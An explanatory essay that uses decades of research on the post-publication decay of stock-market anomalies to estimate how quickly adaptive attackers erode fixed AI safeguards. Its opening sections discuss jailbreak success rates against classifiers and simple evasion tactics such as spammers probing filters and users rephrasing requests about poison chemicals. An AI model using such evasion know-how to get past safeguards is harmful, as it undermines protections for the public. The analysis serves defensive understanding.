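# What the decay of trading strategies shows about how fast adversaries erode AI safeguards

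## What trading profits and AI safeguards have in common

Alpha decay is the fall over time in the profit that a trading strategy earns beyond the normal reward for its risk. Its best-known cause is that other traders learn of the strategy and copy it. AI safeguards such as spam filters, fraud detectors and chatbot protections also face people who learn to get around them. Finance researchers have used decades of prices to measure alpha decay many times, and their results may give a rough guide to how fast a fixed safeguard loses its advantage once opponents can study it.

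### Alpha and arbitrage

Investors usually demand a higher average return for holding riskier investments. Alpha is the part of an investment's return above what its risk would predict. If a fund returns 9 percent in a year and investments with the same risk would have returned 7, its alpha is 2 percentage points. People who look for alpha often look for anomalies, which researchers also call predictors. These are measurable traits of companies that have predicted which stocks earn more than others. Company size is one, because shares in small companies have earned more than shares in large ones. Momentum is another, because stocks that have recently done well have tended to keep outperforming.

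McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors from 80 academic studies. For most of them, they sorted stocks by the trait, bought the fifth with the highest predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing a share and selling it, hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. The combined return from the two positions is called the long-short return. It is a convenient measure of a predictor's value because swings in the whole market largely cancel out. It differs from alpha because part of it may be compensation for a risk that the purchased stocks share.

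Suppose that stocks with a certain trait are too cheap. A trader who notices this buys them, which pushes their price up and leaves a smaller bargain for the next trader. This is arbitrage, in the loose sense of trading against a mispricing. In McLean and Pontiff's data, the average long-short return was 58 percent lower after publication than in the original studies, though some of that drop reflects chance patterns in the old data rather than trading by rivals.

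Publicity should not affect a return that fairly compensates investors for risk. McLean and Pontiff cite the economist John Cochrane's point that investors who hear about such a return have no reason to change their portfolios, so it persists. Falling profits are consistent with competition but don't prove it. Lee (2025), in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, points out that returns can also fall because of luck or changes in volatility, trading costs or the reward for risk.

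### Safeguards and the people who probe them

The safeguards considered here are filters, classifiers and trained refusals. A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. A trained refusal is a language model's tendency to decline certain requests because its developer trained it to. A safeguard counts as fixed if its operator does not update it during the period considered.

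An adaptive adversary observes how a safeguard responds and changes tactics accordingly. For example, a spammer might send test messages to his own account, see which ones reach the inbox and rewrite the others. Safeguards also lose accuracy when nobody is attacking them, because customers change what they buy and people change how they write. Drift is any change over time in the data that a classifier sees, whether or not an adversary causes it. It complicates the study of safeguards much as shifting risk complicates the study of returns.

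Researchers usually score a safeguard by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that get past it. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports this rate for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. When Anthropic added classifiers that check both what users type and what its chatbot, Claude, writes back, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The 4.4 percent was measured at one moment, and the comparison with trading bears on how that rate changes after attackers have had a year with the same classifiers.

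### Two readings of the comparison

Traders and attackers can be matched up in two ways, and it is easy to slide from one to the other without noticing.

In the safeguard-as-strategy reading, attackers erode a safeguard's protection the way competitors erode a trading strategy's edge. For example, a spam filter might learn that a certain phrase marks junk mail. The rule works until spammers figure it out and start dropping the phrase, and then it catches less and less. Slow decay is good for the public in this reading, because the defender's protection lasts longer.

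The weakness-as-mispricing reading compares a flaw in the safeguard to a mispriced stock. Suppose the same filter fails to recognize words with a digit in place of a letter. The spammers who exploit that gap correspond to the traders who profit from the mispricing. In this reading, the attackers' gain decays when the operator notices the gap and retrains the filter, so fast decay is good for the operator. But trading on a mispricing shrinks it, whereas spammers can keep using a gap in a fixed filter without narrowing it.

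Suppose the time that trading strategies take to lose half their profit also applied to AI safeguards. If a safeguard is like a trading strategy, that time would estimate how long a defense lasts. If a weakness in a safeguard is like a mispricing, it would estimate how long an exploit lasts, which depends on how quickly defenders make repairs. The opening question is about a safeguard that nobody updates and that therefore gets no repairs, so the comparison with a trading strategy is the one that applies.

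### Three quantities

Describing how an advantage erodes takes more than one number, but three are nearly enough: the time until the first successful exploitation, the time until half the effect is gone, and the level at which the decline stops.

The time to first successful exploitation runs from the day a safeguard goes into use until somebody gets past it. It matters most where one success does great harm. It also depends heavily on how many people are trying and how hard, so a safeguard that survived a month of light testing may be weaker than one that fell in a week to a large paid effort. If nobody succeeds by the end of a test, the result is only a lower bound. Finance has no good counterpart, because outsiders rarely see the first rival trade. Researchers use the publication date of the academic study as a stand-in. McLean and Pontiff acknowledge that this date is a rough substitute,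 because some traders read the working paper early and others may not read the article until years after it appears.

To measure the time until half the effect is gone, we first have to define the effect. For a safeguard, a natural choice is the difference it makes compared with no safeguard. In Anthropic's test, the safeguard lowered the attack success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, a difference of 81.6 percentage points. Half of that effect would be gone when the rate had climbed back to 45.2 percent. For a predictor, the effect is its long-short return in the original study.

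The floor is the level at which the decline stops, once opponents have done all they are going to do. It is the hardest of the three to observe, because a decline that has paused looks the same as one that has ended. An average over the years after publication, such as McLean and Pontiff's, doesn't measure the floor, because it combines the early years, when a strategy's returns may still be falling, with the later ones.

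### Half-life and its assumptions

It is tempting to compress all this into a half-life, the time in which a quantity falls by half. If an effect starts at E₀ and loses the same proportion of itself in every period, its size at time t is

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−kt)

where k is the decay rate. Setting E(t) equal to half of E₀ and solving for t gives

half-life = ln 2 / k ≈ 0.693 / k

An effect with a decay rate of 0.058 per month has a half-life of about 12 months. The half-life doesn't depend on the effect's starting size, so every halving takes the same amount of time.

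This holds only for exponential decay. The two hypothetical safeguards below have both lost at least half their effect by month 12, but in different ways. Safeguard A decays exponentially. Safeguard B works fully until someone finds a way around it in month 12, and after that it still stops attackers who cannot or will not use the workaround.

| Month | A: exponential decay | B: delayed drop to a floor |
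|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 71 | 100 |
| 12 | 50 | 40 |
| 18 | 35 | 40 |
| 24 | 25 | 40 |
| 30 | 18 | 40 |

An analyst who measured safeguard B only at month 0 and month 12 could fit an exponential curve through the two points and report a half-life of about nine months. The curve would underestimate the effect in both month 6 (63 instead of the actual 100) and month 30 (10 instead of 40). The analyst would also miss that all the damage came at once.

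A floor complicates the half-life even when the decline toward it is smooth. If an effect of 100 decays exponentially toward a floor of 40, the part above the floor halves every ln 2 / k months, as before. But the whole effect reaches 50 only when 10 of the original 60 points above the floor remain, which takes ln 6 / k months, more than two and a half times as long. With a floor of 60, the effect never falls by half.

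A constant half-life assumes that opponents apply steady pressure, that the decay has no floor, and that the last weaknesses are as easy to find as the first. None of this is obviously true of traders. McLean and Pontiff write that they know of no theory that predicts how long the decay should take or what shape it should have, and the evidence on shape is mixed. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021), which covers 72 published strategies, reports that performance falls very fast after publication, which is closer to safeguard B, though it presents its evidence on the causes as only suggestive. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for strategies based on TimesFM, a pretrained model that forecasts series of numbers. Their Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of that return) fell steadily from early 2023 to early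 2025, with no abrupt change when either version of TimesFM came out. The paper interprets this as the market absorbing the model's signals, but the steady decline through both release dates is weak evidence for that, since an unrelated change in the market could also have caused it.

Lee tested a decay curve more directly, on eight standard US return series such as size, value and momentum, with data from 1963 to 2024. The curve was a hyperbola, on which each halving takes twice as long as the one before, so it has no constant half-life. Lee fitted it to each series' Sharpe ratio over the trailing 36 months and compared its forecasts with the simple rule that the next value will equal the last. The simple rule was more accurate for all eight series, but this is weaker evidence against the curve than it seems, because two successive 36-month windows share 35 months of data and can hardly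 differ much. The stronger evidence comes from two of the series, the market as a whole and company profitability, for which the best-fitting curve showed no decay at any date in the 2015–2024 test period. This shows how easily decay can be assumed without being checked, though the result may not extend to newly published anomalies, because these series are broad and long-established.

### Why some advantage should remain

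The case for expecting a floor goes back to *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, *American Economic Review*, June 1980). If prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn anything by doing research. Since research costs money, people would stop doing it, and then prices could not reflect all information.

Grossman and Stiglitz's model has one safe asset and one risky one. Traders can pay a cost c to learn part of the risky asset's return, and the rest is chance. Those who pay are informed. The others see only the price, which reveals some of what the informed know because informed buying pushes it up. Random changes in the asset's supply also move the price, and the uninformed cannot tell the two causes apart. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and there are fewer uninformed traders to profit from, so the gain from being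 informed shrinks. Traders switch between the two groups until both do equally well after accounting for the cost. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

The size of the remaining gap has a simple formula, valid when some traders pay and some do not:

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and the knowable part of the return, so the left side measures how much the price fails to reveal. The traders' risk aversion is a, and n is the quality of the information, the variance of the knowable part divided by the variance of the chance part. With a and n both equal to 1, a cost of 0.05 makes the left side about 11 percent, and doubling the cost makes it about 22 percent. The amount of random noise does not appear in the equation because more noise makes it more profitable to be informed, and just enough additional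 traders buy the information to cancel the noise's effect on the price.

If something similar holds for safeguards, the floor should depend on how much money and effort an attacker needs to find a way through. The model describes where a market settles but not how long it takes to get there, so it applies to the third of the three quantities but not to the two times.

In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004), the finance economist Andrew Lo proposed treating a market as an evolving population. Its members follow simple rules that work well enough, and competition and natural selection weed out the rules that stop working. On this view, markets are usually competitive but not always efficient, and their efficiency depends on who is trading and in what conditions. An edge could fade as imitators arrive and come back after they leave, which neither column of the table above allows for.

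People in computer security noticed the idea early. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Market Efficiency from an Evolutionary Perspective* (2006) recommended the article as fascinating and readable but did not apply it to security. A commenter, Chris Walsh, objected that the article offers no testable hypotheses and that anybody can tell a story that fits the data. The objection has some force here, because a hypothesis that allows edges to fade at any speed, and to return, can't be used to estimate how long one will last.

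Induction is the expectation that past patterns will continue. In *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described markets as places where that expectation undermines itself. According to the summary in a later discussion post, *Seq Rerun Markets are Anti-Inductive*, regularities that people could exploit in the past should not be exploitable in the future. If everybody knows that a stock is about to rise, nobody will sell it at today's price. The blogger Scott Alexander later widened the term. In Slate Star Codex Abridged's *The Influenza Of Evil* (2015), a thing is anti-inductive if it "fights back against your attempts to understand it". That phrase is figurative, since the ones fighting back in a market are other traders.

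Commenters on Yudkowsky's post questioned how far the idea goes. He had illustrated it with a coin, which he explained was a humorous exaggeration of how the world would look if physical objects behaved like market prices. One commenter replied that a coin that has landed heads nine times in a row really is likely to land heads again, whatever anyone believes about it. A contract paying a dollar on heads should then cost about 91 cents (ten elevenths of a dollar), so buying it brings no expected profit. The flip is still predictable, but the change in the contract's price is not. Another commenter made the same point about mortgages, arguing that if defaults by different borrowers really are unrelated, investors noticing this does not make them related. A third answered that it might, since the firms and people who lose money on mortgage securities have mortgages of their own to pay.

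A pattern that a classifier relies on will remain useful if attackers cannot change it, or can change it only with great effort, and it will fail quickly if they can change it with no effort. For example, making a given poison requires the same chemicals even after a filter starts detecting their names, but users can change how they ask about those chemicals within hours.

No author seems to have applied the anti-inductive idea to AI safeguards. The closest argument comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, and draws on security practice rather than finance. ARI argues that AI models, like other things people try to secure, have vulnerabilities that nobody can remove completely, so defenders should aim to make attacks more difficult, expensive and risky. Similarly, in Grossman and Stiglitz's formula, a larger gap survives where it costs more to close. But ARI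 does not estimate how much attacks would cost or how long that cost would protect a model.

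## Stock-market anomalies after publication

McLean and Pontiff measured decay in 97 predictors by comparing each one's earlier and later returns. They took the predictors from peer-reviewed finance, accounting and economics journals, used only those they could rebuild from public data, and followed the returns until 2013.

### Three periods and one regression

McLean and Pontiff split each predictor's history at the last month of data in the original study and at the cover month of the journal issue that published it. On average, the original sample covered 27 years, publication came 56 months after the sample ended, and the record after publication ran for 13 years.

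The 56 months between the end of the original sample and publication help to separate two reasons for a decline. One is overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns in past data for lasting ones. Researchers test many traits and journals prefer strong results, so luck accounts for part of the average published return. The other reason is that traders read the study and act on it. The part of the return due to luck should disappear as soon as the sample ends, before most traders learn of the predictor.

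Suppose a study reports a return of 58 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month, of which 50 are real and 8 are luck. The 8 disappear once the sample ends. Suppose also that a few traders see an early draft and their trading removes another 7, so the return before publication is 43. An outsider sees a drop of 15 and cannot tell how much of it was luck, only that luck explains at most 15. If the return then falls to 24 after publication, the further drop of 19 is the minimum effect of publication. The true effect in this example is 26, because it includes the 7 removed by the early readers.

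To estimate the two drops, McLean and Pontiff ran this regression:

R_it = α_i + β₁ × PostSample_it + β₂ × PostPublication_it + e_it

R_it is the long-short return of predictor i in month t. PostSample equals 1 in the months between the end of the sample and publication, PostPublication equals 1 in the months after publication, and each is 0 otherwise. α_i gives each predictor its own starting level, so β₁ and β₂ measure how far returns moved from that level. e_it is the unexplained remainder.

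The predictors' returns averaged 58.2 basis points a month in the original samples. The average was 15.0 basis points (26 percent) lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 33.7 basis points (58 percent) lower than in the original samples after publication. Overfitting therefore explains at most 26 percentage points of the decline, which leaves at least 32 for publication. A general downward trend in returns does not explain the fall after publication, because it was still 53 percent after controlling for everything that affected all predictors in the same month. Researchers still dispute how much of the fall rival traders caused.

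These percentages are imprecise. The standard error of β₂ is 9 basis points, so a 95 percent confidence interval for the fall after publication runs from about 28 to 88 percent. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put the corresponding range for the 26 percent fall at roughly 0 to 46 percent. The percentages also depend on the method of averaging. If every predictor counts equally, however long its record, the returns in the three periods are 58.2, 40.2 and 26.4 basis points. The declines are then 31 and 55 percent, and the minimum decline attributable to publication shrinks from 32 to 24 percentage points.

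Predictors with higher original returns lost more after publication. One whose original return was one standard deviation (39.5 basis points) above average lost about 22 basis points more than the average predictor. Overfitting would produce this pattern, since the highest returns in any collection tend to include the most luck. Competition would also produce it, since traders prefer the strategies that seem most profitable.

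### The path by year

McLean and Pontiff also estimated the decline for each of the first five years after publication. In the table below, dividing each decline by 58.2 gives the share of the original return that was left. The last two columns show the values expected under two simple patterns of decay.

| Period | Decline (basis points a month) | Share left | Constant half-life | Delayed drop to a floor |
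|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year after the sample | about 0 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Remaining time before publication | a little over 20 | about 65% | 83% | 65% |
| Years 1 and 2 after publication | a little over 20 | about 65% | 70% | 65% |
| Year 3 | 40.8 | 30% | 63% | 41% |
| Year 4 | 43.3 | 26% | 59% | 41% |
| Year 5 | 20.5 | 65% | 56% | 41% |
| After year 5 | 33.9 | 42% | 42% | 41% |

The constant half-life of 11 years comes from an exponential curve that starts at 100 percent when the sample ends and passes through the 42 percent in the last row. That 42 percent is placed about nine years after publication, the middle of the remaining record. The curve overestimates the return in years three and four by more than 30 percentage points. A half-life of about four years would match those two years well but leave only a tenth of the original return in the last row, so no single half-life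 fits both periods.

A delayed drop to a floor fits better overall than the exponential curve. In this pattern, returns hold at about 65 percent until two years after publication, then fall to an average of 41 percent and stay near it. The pattern is off by 11 points in year three and 15 in year four. It fits worse than the exponential curve in year five, when returns rose back to 65 percent before settling lower again.

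The comparison somewhat unfairly favors the floor pattern, which has more adjustable parts and takes its levels from the same data it has to fit. McLean and Pontiff also advise caution with the yearly figures, because splitting the data into single years makes each estimate less precise. The rebound in year five is probably noise, and part of the plunge in the two years before it may be too. The last row is the most reliable of the rows after publication because it covers about eight years for the average predictor, and it is the row that rules out a short half-life.

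Larger collections of predictors show a smoother decline. Chen and Zimmermann followed 207 predictors and plotted their average return over the previous three years. This average was about 25 percent below its original level three years after the sample ended, 40 percent below after five years, and 50 percent below after ten. If each average describes the middle of its three-year window, the implied half-lives are 3.6, 4.7 and 8.5 years. The decay therefore slows over time, as it would if returns were approaching a floor.

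*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) uses a five-year average of returns for 200 published predictors. The average fell for 60 months after the sample ended and then flattened out until month 120. This pattern could reflect either five years of gradual decay or an abrupt drop on the last day of the sample, because a five-year average takes 60 months to replace its old values with new ones. The three-year average used by Chen and Zimmermann has the same defect, but it cannot explain why the returns they report kept falling between the fifth year and the tenth.

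The time an effect takes to halve is fairly consistent across these studies. In McLean and Pontiff's data, returns first drop below half in the third year after publication, about seven years after the original sample ended. Chen and Zimmermann's average falls to half between year five and year ten. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chen and Zimmermann's collection includes most of McLean and Pontiff's predictors.

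These are all averages over many predictors, and an average can decay differently from every predictor in it. If half of the predictors lost their entire return at publication and the other half lost nothing, the average would settle at 50 percent, even though no predictor kept half its return. If each predictor decayed exponentially but at a different speed, the average's rate of decay would fall over time, because the slow-decaying predictors would make up more of the remaining return.

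### Why traders leave some of the return in place

After a predictor is published, the costs that matter are those of acting on it. Anyone with access to a library can learn about it for almost nothing, so the cost of information, which explains why a gap survives in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, can't be the main reason one survives here.

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) disputes the textbook claim that arbitrage needs no capital and carries no risk. Its counterexample uses two futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Both are for the same German government bonds, but one trades in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt must deposit a total of 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If both prices move to 242,500, he collects 2,500 marks from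 each exchange and gets his deposits back.

But the Frankfurt price might rise to 250,000 first. The exchange then charges him 5,000 marks at once, even though the two prices must still meet in the end. He only has to wait if he can find the money, but otherwise he has to close the position at a loss.

The problem gets worse when the trader is investing other people's money, as most professional arbitrageurs do. His clients don't understand the trade well enough to judge it, so they judge him by his results. After a loss they may withdraw their money, just when the mispricing is largest and the trade most attractive. Shleifer and Vishny built a model of this in which pessimistic traders push an asset's price below its true value V and arbitrageurs buy it. While the pessimism lasts, the gap between value and price is

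V − p = S − F

where p is the price, S is the size of the pessimists' shock and F is the money that arbitrageurs have to invest. Suppose the arbitrageurs have invested everything and the price falls by 10 percent. Their funds shrink by 10 percent even if every client stays. If clients react strongly to losses, withdrawals might bring the total to 30 percent. F then falls while S is rising, and the gap widens from both sides. Arbitrageurs who foresee this will also take smaller positions from the start.

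Pontiff (2006), in *Costly arbitrage and the myth of idiosyncratic risk*, divided the obstacles to arbitrage into transaction costs, which a trader pays to get in and out of a position, and holding costs, which build up for as long as he keeps it. Transaction costs are highest for illiquid stocks, which are hard to buy or sell in quantity without moving the price. An important holding cost is idiosyncratic risk, the risk of price movements unrelated to the market or the company's industry. A trader can offset a fall in the whole market by selling other stocks short, but this doesn't protect him if the company he has bought loses its main customer. He therefore buys less of the stock, and more of the mispricing survives.

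McLean and Pontiff tested this by ranking all US stocks from 0 to 1 on each kind of cost, then averaging the ranks of the stocks each predictor selects. Predictors whose stocks averaged 0.1 higher on idiosyncratic risk earned about 21 basis points a month more before publication and 20 more afterward. Predictors that relied on smaller companies also earned more in both periods.

These results give more support to the idea that costs keep returns high than to the idea that costs slow decay. If costs protected returns from rival traders, returns on predictors that are expensive to trade should have declined less after publication. Of the five costs that McLean and Pontiff examined, only trading volume clearly showed this pattern. Predictors that selected heavily traded stocks lost significantly more, about 11 basis points for each tenth of the scale. The differences for idiosyncratic risk,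 company size, dividends and the spread between buying and selling prices were too small to separate from chance. High-cost predictors kept a larger share of their returns, but mainly because they started higher and lost a similar amount.

### Thirty-eight other stock markets

Academic journals circulate internationally, so if publication alone eroded returns, the erosion should appear in many countries. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, looked for it in 39 stock markets between 1980 and 2015. They built 241 anomalies, 80 from McLean and Pontiff's list and 161 others, using one procedure throughout and excluding companies worth less than $10 million.

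In the United States, their results closely matched the earlier ones. The average long-short return was 74 basis points a month in the original sample period, 47 between then and publication, and 29 after publication. In the same kind of regression, the declines from the original sample period were 38 and 62 percent. The 161 additional anomalies lost about the same proportion of their returns as the 80 familiar ones, so the result does not depend on McLean and Pontiff's selection of anomalies.

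None of the other 38 markets showed a reliable decline. When each stock in a portfolio counted equally, the average return abroad was 37 to 48 basis points in the original sample period and 42 to 56 after publication, depending on how Jacobs and Müller grouped the countries. China was the only foreign market with a statistically significant fall after publication, and only when larger companies counted for more. With 38 markets tested, that one result could easily be chance.

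The difference between countries may arise because the foreign anomalies were less profitable to begin with, or involved companies too small to trade. Jacobs and Müller therefore picked anomalies that had earned at least 50 basis points a month both in the United States and in seven large foreign markets, with the two returns less than 25 basis points apart. With these anomalies, returns abroad fell after publication in all 12 versions of the comparison, but the fall was statistically reliable in only three. Among companies larger than the New York Stock Exchange median, weighted equally, returns fell 76 to 82 percent in the United States and 25 to 38 percent abroad. Company size and past profit therefore explain only part of the difference between countries.

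Jacobs and Müller attribute the remainder to barriers that keep arbitrage money out of foreign markets, though they do not establish which barriers matter most. Limits on short selling may be one, since returns fell by about 15 basis points more after publication in countries where investors can sell short than in countries where they cannot. Other candidates are currency risk, local regulation and poorer data. It may also matter that most of the original studies used American data, so an investor in Italy who read one would still have had to find out whether the strategy worked there.

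Like McLean and Pontiff, they found that anomalies earn more when their stocks are harder to arbitrage. In the United States, an anomaly whose stocks had idiosyncratic risk one standard deviation above average earned 24 basis points a month more than the average anomaly in the original sample period. After publication, the advantage fell to 11 basis points. Average returns fell by a similar proportion, so the riskier anomalies here seem to have decayed about as fast as the others.

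### American returns since 2005

McLean and Pontiff's data stop in 2013. Chen and Welch (2026) updated the American record in *What Useful Alphas?*, using about 200 published anomalies. They split the data at the end of 2005, because by then computerized trading was spreading and exchanges had begun quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar. They also separated the larger companies, which make up 90 percent of the market's value. The table gives the median anomaly's long-short return in basis points a month.

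| | All stocks | Larger stocks only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| After 2005 | 19 | 7 |

Among all stocks, the median anomaly kept 40 percent of its earlier return, close to the level where McLean and Pontiff's yearly figures settled. Among larger stocks, it kept only 27 percent. Limits to arbitrage would predict this difference, since large companies' shares are the easiest to trade in quantity. Using averages instead of medians gives similar shares of the earlier return, 44 and 29 percent.

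The resemblance to the earlier figure is partly a coincidence, because Chen and Welch divided their data by calendar date, not publication date. Some of the anomalies were still unpublished when the later period began, and others were already well known for years of the earlier one. Trading also became much cheaper between the two periods. The 60 percent fall therefore combines the effects of publication and better technology, which Chen and Welch do not try to separate.

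Seven basis points a month is less than 1 percent a year and hard to distinguish from zero. The median anomaly among larger stocks had a t-statistic (average return divided by standard error) of 0.45, while researchers usually look for about 2. Chen and Welch also tested whether a few anomalies might still work even if most had faded. If every true return were zero, the t-statistics would have a variance of about 1 by chance alone. The actual variance was 1.09, so luck could explain about 92 percent of it. After they corrected for this, the estimated return of the best performer, a measure of company profitability, fell from 66 basis points a month to 6.

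That correction pulls every return toward zero. Chen and Welch acknowledge that it would also be reasonable to pull returns toward the group's average of 8 basis points, which would leave the best performer with about 13. Their test shows that an investor could not have told good anomalies from bad ones by their returns after 2005, but it is weaker evidence that the average return was zero.

None of these returns, including the floor near 40 percent, accounts for trading costs. Chen and Welch cite earlier work by Chen and the finance researcher Mihail Velikov, who subtracted those costs from the returns of 204 anomalies across all stocks. After 2005 the average anomaly lost about 1 basis point a month, and it earned only about 4 basis points when investors traded as cheaply as possible. An investor would have kept almost nothing after paying the costs, which may be why competition didn't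 eliminate the remaining returns.

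## How much of the decline other traders cause

Returns can fall after publication even if no trader reads the study. Some of the original return may have been luck, or strategies in general may have become less profitable around the time of publication. McLean and Pontiff attributed at least 32 percentage points of the 58 percent decline they measured to publication, but researchers who later studied similar sets of predictors found much weaker signs of a publication effect.

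### What each cause would look like

A return that came from overfitting falls as soon as the original sample ends. In an extreme test, Chen and colleagues formed 3,160 long-short portfolios by sorting companies on the first, second and third letters of their ticker symbols. They kept the portfolios with t-statistics above 2 during the sample period of a published study. After that period, those portfolios had an average return of about zero, because a company's ticker symbol has nothing to do with its prospects.

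If traders act on a study, the return on the predictor it describes should fall around publication, or somewhat earlier if drafts circulate. Trading should also increase in the stocks the predictor selects. Similar unpublished predictors should lose much less of their return.

A general change in markets would lower all returns at about the same calendar date. For example, the cheaper, computerized trading of the 2000s made it easier to exploit all kinds of mispricing. Other traders would still have caused much of the decline, but they would not have needed the study to do so. Evidence for a general change therefore weakens only the claim that publication triggered the decline.

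| Cause | When returns fall | Similar unpublished predictors | Trading in the selected stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | When the original sample ends | Fall as much | No change |
| Traders who read the study | Around publication | Fall less | Rises after publication |
| General change in markets | At the same date for all predictors | Fall as much | May rise, as in other stocks |

### Fragile strategies and tradable ones

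*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, by Antoine Falck, Adam Rej and David Thesmar, examines which strategies decay the most. If arbitrage causes the decay, it should be worst for strategies that are easy to trade on a large scale. If overfitting causes it, it should be worst for strategies with complicated formulas or with past profits that depended on a few observations.

The study rebuilt 72 published strategies and dropped 12 whose Sharpe ratio in the original period was below 0.3. For the remaining 60, the Sharpe ratio was about 43 percent lower after publication. The study then divided each strategy's later Sharpe ratio by its original one and tried to predict the result.

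Four of their measures describe how easily arbitrageurs could use the strategy: how long it holds its stocks, how liquid those stocks are, how large the companies are, and how large the companies it shorts are. The overfitting measures include the number of operations in the strategy's formula and how much the Sharpe ratio falls without the most profitable 0.1 percent of observations. They kept the year of publication separate because it could reflect either cause. Later researchers may have searched the data harder, and hedge funds may have become quicker to copy published strategies.

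The year of publication alone explained 30 percent of the variation in decay between strategies, with each later year adding about 5 percentage points to the loss. The overfitting measures alone explained 15 percent, and the arbitrage measures alone explained 11 percent. All of these together explained 47 percent, and leaving out the arbitrage measures reduced this only to 45 percent.

The 2021 draft concluded that both forces contribute. The 2022 journal version concluded more firmly that "the balance of evidence is in favor of the overfitting story."

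The firmer verdict is hard to justify. With fewer than 60 strategies, the difference between 15 and 11 percent is small. The year of publication, which explains the most, could also reflect a general change in markets. A strategy published in 2005 has only been tested since publication in the era of cheap trading, while one published in 1985 has about 20 years of post-publication results from before that era. One result also points away from overfitting. Strategies that barely passed the usual statistical tests should owe the most to luck and so decay the most, but whether the original t-statistic was below 3 explained only 1 percent of the variation in decay. Falck, Rej and Thesmar write that they expected otherwise.

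The method also cannot show how much of the average decay traders cause, because it only explains why some strategies decay more than others. If traders removed 30 percent of the return from every strategy, the arbitrage measures would explain none of the variation in decay, even though traders had caused most of the decline.

The timing of the decay gives some support to a publication effect. Average profits began to weaken about a year and a half before publication, and Falck, Rej and Thesmar connect this with circulating drafts. The studies in McLean and Pontiff's collection became available about a year before journal publication on average, counting drafts on SSRN, an online archive of working papers. The original samples had ended almost five years before publication, so a decline due only to luck should have begun much earlier. But Falck, Rej and Thesmar also thought the decay might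 be too fast for arbitrage money to explain.

### A placebo for publication

To measure the effect of publication, Chen and colleagues compared published predictors with a control group of unpublished strategies. A computer had found these strategies by searching accounting data, without any theory of why they should work.

They started with 242 quantities, such as a company's inventories, debts and market value. They divided these by one another, and divided yearly changes by earlier values, to get about 29,000 ratios. For each of 173 published predictors, they selected the ratios with t-statistics above 2 in the original study's sample period, typically about 6,000. They scaled all the returns to average 100 basis points a month in that period, then compared the predictor's later returns with those of the ratios.

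The published predictors kept about 53 percent of their return after the sample ended, and the mined ones kept about 51 percent. The mined returns also followed a similar path over time, including a dip around month 210. If publication had removed a third of the return, the published predictors should have kept far less than the mined ones.

The figures are slightly different in the December 2025 version, where published predictors kept 56 percent of their return and mined ones kept 50 or 51 percent, according to Varma's *The Emperor Has No Alpha*. After adjustment for exposure to the whole market, the figures were 60 and 52 percent. After further adjustment for company size, value and momentum, the mined predictors did better. A publication effect would make published predictors keep less of their return than mined ones. Before adjustment they kept more, though Varma notes that the margins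 of error overlap.

The mined ratios may not be a clean placebo, because publication could affect them too. A mined ratio might resemble a published predictor so closely that readers of the study end up trading it. To check, Chen and colleagues removed every mined strategy whose correlation with its published counterpart was above 0.10, and the results changed little. They also separated out the mined strategies that were highly correlated with any earlier published predictor. The remaining ones generally earned somewhat less after the sample ended, whereas contamination would have made them hold up better. However, investment firms can search accounting data themselves, so they may already know of strategies that were never published.

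A second problem is that luck could account for different shares of the two groups' original returns. Suppose a published predictor and a mined one both start at 100 basis points. If 80 of the published predictor's are real and traders then remove 30, it ends up at 50. The mined predictor also ends up at 50 if only 50 of its basis points are real and nobody trades on it. The comparison would then miss the 30 basis points that traders removed after publication.

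Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by matching predictors more closely, with t-statistics within 10 percent of each other and average returns within 30 percent. The results were similar. But matching on t-statistics can't remove the problem entirely, because predictors with similar t-statistics can owe very different shares of their returns to luck. The ticker portfolios also had t-statistics above 2, and nothing remained of their returns.

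The published predictors provide another test, because traders should not compete away a return that fairly compensates for risk. The original researchers attributed 34 of the 173 predictors to risk, yet these lost 66 percent of their return after the sample ended, compared with 43 percent for the rest. The difference between the groups is only marginally significant, but the fall in the risk group is well established. Chen and colleagues conclude that academic reviewers often mistake mispricing for risk. Overfitting or a general change in markets could also lower returns in both groups.

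### Themes from 1980 and the break after 2004

A separate exercise gives clearer evidence that overfitting isn't the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues searched only returns from 1963 to 1980, when few of the predictors now in the literature had appeared. They ranked possible numerators for a ratio by their average t-statistic across 65 possible denominators, then examined the best 20.

All 20 belonged to themes that finance researchers wrote about later, in one case soon after. Companies that invested heavily, issued shares or debt, or built up inventories tended to have poor returns afterward. Important studies of these themes appeared between 1996 and 2004, so a computer could have found the patterns decades before journals published them.

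On average, these returns did not fall between 1981 and 2004, although they would have dropped in 1981 if luck had produced them. After 2004 they were 35 to 40 percent as large as in the original period. Strategies based on growth in a company's total assets, for instance, earned 86 basis points a month until 1980, about 90 from 1981 to 2004 and about 28 afterward.

This rules out overfitting as the main cause of decay for these 20, but they were the strongest of a very large set, and weaker results probably owe more to luck. It is also hard to tell which of the two remaining causes was responsible, because by 2004 most of the themes had been published and trading had become cheap.

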